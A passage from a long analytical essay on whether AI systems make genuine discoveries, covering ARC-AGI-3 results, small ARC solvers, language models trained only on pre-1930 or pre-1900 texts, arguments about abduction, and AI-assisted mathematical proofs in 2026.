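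The foundation keeps the Standard results because it thinks a truly general system should cope with that setup, and because the setup allows a fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter score is a better measure of how far a model's concepts reach, because the people in the foundation's study also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

Researchers at Duke University built a game-specific harness while looking at three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game they had not used, but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, tried a more general approach. Their harness has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% and a pair of Anthropic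 models 99%. The team used a stronger model or setting to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better result, which raised the scores somewhat. Still, the models had the same weights as when they had done far worse on these games, so much of the ability must already have been in them.

### Astra's efficiency

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. Models tended either to fail to understand a game at all or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even once they could win.

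Astra also invented its own shorthand for each game. Its notes recorded where objects were, which click controlled what, and the order in which to extend or shorten the parts of a mechanism. When the foundation also let it write code, it built up small programs for one game, first to find a way through a maze, then to fight guards, then to predict patrols. It was building a representation of the game as it played. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had far more data about its subject than Astra had about any one game, but it never found such a compact law.

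However, actions are only one of the resources used to play a game, and this scoring does not count thinking between actions. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Chollet's formula also divides by priors and experience, and Astra learned from far more text than any person could read. Whether that training counts as prior knowledge or experience depends on when one starts counting, as it did for McCoy and Griffiths's network. Either way, the number of actions doesn't include that training, so although Astra learned a new game in fewer moves than people did, it is not necessarily the more efficient learner over its whole history.

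These results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks only interpolate, unless OpenAI trained Astra on games very much like the hidden ones. Outsiders do not know whether it did. Marcus's other explanation, that a separate component deserves the credit, doesn't fit well, because the official tests used no checking program like Lean and the harness only stored and summarised what the model had written. But the games were of the middle grade of novelty, since the designers built every one from objects, collisions, goals and other familiar parts, and meant the difficulty to come from combining them.

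### Priors written by hand and priors learned from scratch

Buckner proposed comparing agents programmed with abstract knowledge to agents that have only general faculties. Small ARC-AGI solvers allow a rough version of that comparison.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide its search for short programs that reproduce the example grids. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 test, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, more than NVARC had scored alone in 2025.

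CompressARC is a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. Its training favours the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about as many as the 2020 winner, which used a library of hand-written operations. It solved 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Networks that also train on other puzzles do better. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde got almost the same results from a small transformer trained for an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). By December 2026, a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

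| System | Source of its priors | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Core knowledge written in | – | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | Architecture and a preference for short descriptions | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Training on other puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training on other puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| 76-million-weight network | Training from scratch | – | 35.69% |

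The last network beat AlexNot even with NVARC's help, so designers do not have to write core knowledge into a machine to get this far. But "from scratch" is a little misleading. CompressARC's architecture treats all colours and orientations alike, which rules out many wrong answers in advance. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. People made those puzzles to convey core knowledge, so a network trained on them learns it from carefully prepared examples. Infants have no such examples, and the evidence about whether they need them comes from the studies of newborn animals, not from these scores.

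Without any training, AlexNot did better on ARC-AGI-2 than the two networks that trained on other puzzles and scored 7% and 8%. This is evidence that AlexNot's written-in knowledge helps, but it is weaker than the evidence Buckner's controlled comparison would give, because the systems differ in many other ways.

### Invention as the next test

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues thought that AI could reliably take over tasks only where the model already had enough knowledge of the field and could check its answers automatically. They did not consider human reasoning tied to knowledge in the same way. This contrast seems overstated, since a chess master who takes up chemistry has to start almost from the beginning. They also said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary ideas were science fiction.

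The foundation called Astra's result a step change but declined to call Astra a general intelligence. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, while real-world problems often have none of these features. According to Faisal, the foundation also said in its December announcement that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cited that year's mathematical proofs as examples.

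The ARC Prize Foundation thinks AI systems still lack the ability to come up with new ideas, as opposed to applying known ones. It calls this the invention gap and plans to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. That version would test the highest grade of novelty, which earlier versions excluded by assuming a fixed list of concepts.

ARC-AGI-4 will be difficult to design. In 2024 Chollet wrote that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few people can invent a new concept in a 90-minute session, so ARC-AGI-4 may have to use tasks that ordinary people find hard. The designers will also have to show that a model's idea was not already in its training data, which they cannot inspect.

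## Language models trained only on old texts and asked for later discoveries

Developers can keep an idea out of a model's training data by using only texts written before anyone had the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) discusses another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity as the target.

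In general relativity, matter and energy curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths. This is a new concept, the highest grade of novelty. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They list examples of AI discoveries for the first two and put a question mark for the third.

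A model trained only on texts up to 1911 could already have read some of the ideas behind general relativity. Einstein realized in 1907 that a person falling freely feels no gravity, and in 1911 he used this idea to calculate that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory gives about 1.7 arcseconds because it includes the curvature of space. A model that answered 0.83 might have read that figure, but deriving 1.7 would mean going beyond anything published by then. Scoring answers by such numbers would be safer than judging whether they sound like relativity.

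### What a cutoff date rules out

Outsiders can't list everything a frontier model has read, but they can know that a model trained only on texts from before a cutoff date hasn't read about later discoveries. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model might still recognise the discovery.

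A training cutoff is reliable only if the documents are dated correctly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on texts dated no later than 1913, but it still reproduced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library records that gave every volume in a series the date of the first. Old books can also have new introductions, and modern text-recognition programs sometimes insert modern facts into the pages they transcribe.

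Luo and colleagues tested several dated models on 1,744 historical events. Talkie, a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, showed some knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or about nine events. GPT-1900, with a cutoff of 1900, scored 13.5% and 0.2%. Its measured leakage is lower partly because its recall is poor, which also limits how much leaked material it reproduces. A low average leakage rate isn't enough for the 1911 test, because a single misdated chapter on relativity could invalidate it.

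### Talkie and the world after 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks and worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

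Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because general relativity was well known by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but they give no results for these. What they did measure was how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

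surprise = −log₂ *P* / *n*

where *P* is the probability the model gives the description and *n* is its length in bytes, which in English is about the number of characters. Average surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different list of events. The dated models' surprise, measured in bits per byte, began to rise around their cutoff dates and was higher overall for later events. An increase of 0.4 bits per byte would make a 100-character description about a trillion times less probable. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the decades, so the later descriptions were not just harder to predict in general.

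Surprise shows how far a text lies from the training distribution, but it is weak evidence of what the model could work out. Most of the events were new instances of familiar kinds, such as elections, wars and disasters, and nobody in 1930 could have predicted the names in them. A more informative test would pair each true description with a plausible false one and compare the probabilities talkie assigns to them.

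The team's other experiment used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s. They gave models trained on old texts a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. Under this generous rule, a model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it. Even so, the models trained on old texts did far worse than those trained on the web, though their scores rose slightly with size. No model of either kind solved much more than a quarter of the problems.

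Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also be a lucky copying error, since talkie had many attempts. Asking for another encoding function and counting how often the same change appeared would help show which it was. If talkie did understand the task, its answer showed the middle grade of novelty. Ciphers and the idea of undoing an operation are much older than 1930, and the prompt supplied the notation, so talkie only had to combine them.

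### GPT-1900 and the nature of light

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something closer to Hassabis's test. In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether the model could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

Hla gave GPT-1900 observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. In its best answer on the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Most of its answers failed, and it tended to imitate the language of old physics books without connecting the facts. These results come from Zhang (2026), a Chinese newspaper's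 summary of a September report in *Nature*.

The answer about pulses sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries energy in separate packets, now called photons. But Einstein also said how much energy each packet has:

*E* = *hν* − *W*

Here *ν* is the frequency of the light, *h* is a constant, *W* is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal, and *E* is the most energy it can have after escaping. Violet light has packets of about 3.1 electronvolts. An electron needs about 2.3 to escape from sodium, so it can leave with up to 0.8. Red light has packets of about 1.8 electronvolts, so it frees no electrons from sodium, however bright it is. "Separate pulses" doesn't imply any of this. The idea also wasn't entirely new. Isaac Newton had thought light consisted of particles, and some physicists of the 1890s described X-rays as pulses, so GPT-1900 may have been recombining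 ideas from its training data.

Its later training also steered it toward modern physics. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists three stages after the initial training: more physics texts, practice at answering physics questions, and reinforcement learning on contradictions between experiments and nineteenth-century physics. The last stage covered subjects including the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the light given off by hot bodies, which Hla knew had led to modern physics.

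If the scores favoured answers closer to modern physics, they gave the model feedback that nobody could have given Einstein. Its successes still have some value, because the model had to produce a promising answer before training could reward it. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern language models, which could have introduced modern ideas despite the cutoff.

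The card reports a physics score of 0.58 for this version but doesn't explain the scale or give a score from before the reinforcement learning. It also says the version comes from the point in training with the highest score on the evaluation. Choosing a version this way tends to exaggerate its ability, because some of the variation in scores between versions is luck.

### Whether induction and deduction can produce new axioms

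Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the failure has a deeper cause. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as a case study. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A new theory needs new axioms, and the possible sources are induction, deduction and abduction.
2. Induction finds patterns in observations. It could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the observations almost perfectly and left no error to learn from.
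3. Deduction works out what follows from axioms, so it cannot supply the axioms themselves.
4. That leaves abduction, which proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. Einstein did this by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof.
5. Language models have mastered induction and are mastering deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on. They therefore cannot make the jump to new axioms.

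The claim that there was no error to learn from is too strong. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Zahavy replies that astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, Vulcan, and that an AI would have done the same. But by 1911 astronomers had looked for Vulcan during several eclipses without finding it.

There was also a strange coincidence. In Newton's theory, a body's inertial mass *m*<sub>i</sub> measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass *m*<sub>g</sub> measures how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

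*a* = (*m*<sub>g</sub> / *m*<sub>i</sub>) · *g*

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Nothing in the theory requires the two masses to be equal, yet experiments had found them equal to about one part in a billion. Zahavy counts this as a success for Newton. A learner that looked for the simplest description of the data might instead ask why it needs two quantities that never differ. Zahavy objects that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, and that Einstein had to go through years of complicated and mistaken equations to reach it. This is a good reason to think the search would be hard, but not that it would be impossible.

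Theories can also conflict with each other even when each fits the observations. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes judging a theory partly by how well it fits established principles. By that standard, general relativity would have looked good in 1915 to anyone who accepted special relativity, but bad to anyone who relied on the physics of 1900. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice such conflicts, but argues that noticing one doesn't tell it which axiom to change. The argument does establish that reducing prediction errors is not enough, as the orbit network that missed Newton's law also suggests.

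Deduction cannot produce axioms from nothing, but it can narrow the choice between them. In 1910 the physicist Vladimir Ignatowsky started from the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, together with the symmetries of space and time. He derived the rule for converting one observer's time into another's:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*V*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*V*²)

Here *v* is the observers' relative speed, *x* is the position of an event, and *V* is a constant speed that the derivation does not determine. If *V* is infinite, then *t*′ = *t* and everyone shares the same time, as Newton thought. If *V* is the speed of light, the equation is Einstein's rule. Deduction had reduced the choice to the value of *V*, which could be found by experiment.

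*On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) likewise argues that physicists could have reached special relativity by reasoning available in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Both derivations benefit from hindsight, since nobody before Einstein questioned in quite this way whether time is the same for everyone. Still, a system that dropped familiar assumptions one at a time and worked out the consequences might have found the same derivations.

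Zahavy's evidence that Einstein needed physical imagination comes largely from Einstein's own recollections, which are incomplete. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) points out that his later accounts of special relativity made it seem to arise from tensions within physics and left out the groundwork of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) shows that summaries of Lorentz's theory were available in Bern, where Einstein worked, before he submitted his 1905 paper.

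The elevator example also suggests that sensation was not the crucial part. If someone in a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space at 9.8 metres per second per second lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if they had fallen under Earth's gravity. Newton's equations already predict this. Einstein's new step was to suppose that no experiment in the box, including one with light, could distinguish acceleration from gravity.

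A beam of light crosses an accelerating box three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. In that time the acceleration shifts the box about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres relative to the beam, less than the width of a proton, so the light seems to bend by that amount. Gravity must therefore bend light too. The effect is too small for anyone to feel or see, but the reasoning can be written down in words and equations.

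Zahavy recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, and *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a language model that can use one while it reasons. This might help a model identify useful questions. But a simulator contains only the physics that its designers built in or that it learned from its training data. One that followed Newton's laws would show the hammer and feather landing together, but could not show whether gravity bends light.

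Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI puzzles require abduction, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since passed 90%. This is evidence against the view that language models are generally unable to form explanations, though finding a rule for coloured grids is much easier than finding a new principle of physics.

### What Einstein had and the models lacked

GPT-1900's failure can't settle whether a model trained only on old texts could make later discoveries, because the model is weak at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday situations, on which guessing would score about 25%.

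| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The modern style of the questions puts the older models at a disadvantage, but it explains only part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable everyday questions in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose only from 32.3% to 36.0%. A model that does this badly at school science would not be expected to discover relativity.

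Einstein had a physics degree, colleagues to argue with, and experiments to draw on. When he needed the mathematics of curved spaces in 1912, he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Even then, they mistakenly rejected nearly correct equations, and Einstein did not correct the error until November 1915. GPT-1900 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, far less than the length of Einstein's first paper on relativity. It also learned only from English texts, while much of the relevant physics was in German. Hla's sister model *GPT-1905* is no larger, but its training data has a later cutoff and contains about 40 billion tokens, including early work by Lorentz and Max Planck that GPT-1900 lacks.

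A much larger model would be a fairer test, but old text is scarce and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release an intermediate model in the summer of 2026. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

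Frontier models are far more capable, and some have produced new mathematics, but they were all trained on texts about relativity. Developers could narrow the gap by taking a model trained only on old texts and teaching it to reason with mathematical problems that a program generates and checks. These problems would add no later physics. Developers could then give the model weeks to work, keep notes and run calculations, as Einstein did over years. If it still failed, that would be better evidence for Zahavy's view, though almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

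Another approach is to change the physics instead of the training data. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests current models in invented worlds whose laws they cannot have read about, so researchers can use the strongest models available. But the designers have to write the laws, so a model may be able to state them using concepts it already has.

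## Mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026

AI systems solved many previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, two years after a dispute over whether language models could reason through school arithmetic. Unsolved problems offer another way to test for discovery. Nobody has published the answer, so it can't be in the training data. Developers can also use their strongest models instead of weak ones trained on old texts. The training data may still contain every idea that the solution needs, so judging how new a solution is means finding out which of its ideas were already published.

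### Reworded school problems and longer puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 word problems from a standard school-level test and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored slightly lower on the new versions. Scores dropped more when the team added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 points and a much smaller model's score by about 65. The team suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

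Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in 2025 that many of the small drops in accuracy could be chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score anywhere between 76% and 84%. They added that the new numbers were often larger, which made the arithmetic harder. Their reply does not explain the errors on problems with useless numbers, such as the one about kiwis. But school problems rarely contain useless numbers, and the original study did not check how often people make the same mistake.

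A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved short versions, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten discs, which need 1,023 moves. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were still well within their output limits. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

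Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models could only fail them. It also reported that several models could write a correct program for 15 discs when they did not have to list every move. Lawsen later called the reply partly a joke and admitted it contained mistakes, but the objection about the impossible puzzles was right. A sudden collapse also needn't mean that a model has lost the rule. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve the five-disc puzzle in 73% of attempts and the ten-disc puzzle in about one in 29,000.

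Models improved quickly after that. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). But even the best models of late 2026 are still sensitive to wording. They average only 86% on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions when they must get every variant right on repeated tries.

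### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Away from the edges, each grid point also has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, such as the one three steps across and four up, so shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives about 6*n* pairs. Shrinking it by a factor of √325 instead gives about 12*n*. Larger gains need much larger grids, so the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> once *n* is large enough.

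Paul Erdős conjectured that *n* points in the plane have at most *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup> pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes the new arrangement as a modification of Erdős's grid, built in a space of many dimensions. Each point of the new grid is a list of *f* complex numbers, and each complex number is a point in a plane. Suppose the grid has *A*<sup>*f*</sup> points, and that each has on average *u*<sup>*f*</sup> partners that differ from it by a distance of exactly 1 in every entry of the list. If we keep only one entry from each list, we get points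 in an ordinary plane, and the partners are still one unit apart. With *n* = *A*<sup>*f*</sup>, the number of pairs is

½ · *n* · *u*<sup>*f*</sup> = ½ · *n*<sup>1 + log *u* / log *A*</sup>

If *A* were 1,000 and *u* were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1. The exponent stays the same as *f* grows, which contradicts the conjecture. The difficult part is finding number systems in which *u* stays large enough for every *f*.

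*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the tools for this to published work in algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of such systems. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown that the towers can have the property that supplies the partners, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument. Other mathematicians had already applied the towers to codes and to packing spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

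Sawin explains that this step was easy to miss because replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives the same bound, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited dimension, and found the idea of increasing the dimension frightening because it so often fails.

People contributed little to the discovery. OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced this proof in a single attempt. Afterwards, people improved the exposition, and Alon and colleagues shortened the argument and extended it.

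Experts disagree about how original the model's counterexample was. Arul Shankar credits the model with ingenious ideas of its own. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but that nobody had a reason to ask. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the remaining work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. Here the hints would include "look for a counterexample" and "let the dimension increase". Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human result on a closely related problem.

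According to Zhang, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study of planetary orbits, calls the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. But he adds that, unlike Einstein, the model was still combining ideas from the literature. This assessment seems right. Most of the proof is recombination, the middle grade of novelty, but a grid whose dimension grows while the points stay in a plane adds something beyond its published parts.

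### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn each list of numbers into another list. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that nearby points never land in the same place. The conjecture was that for polynomials in complex numbers, such a map is also reversible globally.

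In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came from work with the AI model Claude Fable. With *p* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

- *p*³*z* + *y*²*p*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xp*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

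Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for a map of this degree, well over a thousand coefficients of the determinant may have to vanish, while the three degree-seven polynomials in three variables have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. He concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

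Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial. But if we know that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1, only one pair is possible. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The remaining step is to restrict the pairs so that they form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one restriction works, but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

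Multiplying polynomials and testing whether two of them share a root are very old mathematics. Using them to build this map was new, but the formula does not show whether Fable thought of it in these terms or reached it another way. The published credits also do not separate Fable's contribution from Alpöge's in any detail. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

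The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. One equivalent form says that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

On the left, π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is a standard estimate of it. There are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is about 130, within the formula's bound of about 550. Computers had checked an enormous number of cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

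Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. Their proof comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. The method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method had no clear counterpart for the ordinary primes.

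Alpöge had studied the problem since student days and steered the work towards a simpler setting that combined two ideas, one of them new. Alpöge had recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in a result that OpenAI published in October. To imitate the repeated zeros, Alpöge and Claude then used a chain of *theta lifts*, known operations that each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, a length that astonished Alpöge. Claude also did most of the technical work in an area where Alpöge had little expertise.

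The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and used a second, independently written program to check the 1,484,729 statements on which the theorems depend. Neither check found an error. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Five days after the announcement, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

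Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they are still working out which steps are new. Stepanov's method, theta lifts and many other results that the Lean files use were already in the literature. The main new idea seems to be using long chains of lifts in place of repeated zeros. If so, it is a stronger example of a new abstraction than the unit distance proof, although a person chose the direction of the collaboration that produced it.

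### Hundreds of other problems

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, a larger sample than the three famous results, which could be lucky exceptions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By 10 October it had withdrawn three solutions and repaired 14.

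A success rate of one problem in eleven is a useful corrective to lists of triumphs, but the successes still count because all of these problems had been open. Some of the new results surprised specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature, and it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in these papers once they understand them.

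*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) noted in August that it is hard to measure how much faster mathematics is moving. It suggested counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium problems. djbinder instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

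This ranking prevents anyone from picking problems because AI solved them, as long as the count excludes papers written in response to the solutions. It favours problems with well-known names and measures attention rather than difficulty, but the jump from four a year to 32 in half a year is far too large for those biases to explain.

Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. The share was similar in the October release, at 78 of 372 results, or 21%. AI systems are therefore not succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples. This helps to test an idea that Gowers raised in May, when he was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample. He thought a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would have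 seemed to need a major new idea.

### Broad knowledge and automatic checking

A different explanation is that mathematics is unusually well suited to automation. According to both the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and Chollet and colleagues, automating a field requires enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on answers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), agrees that testing is important but draws a more alarming conclusion. He expects the same methods to work on anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI.

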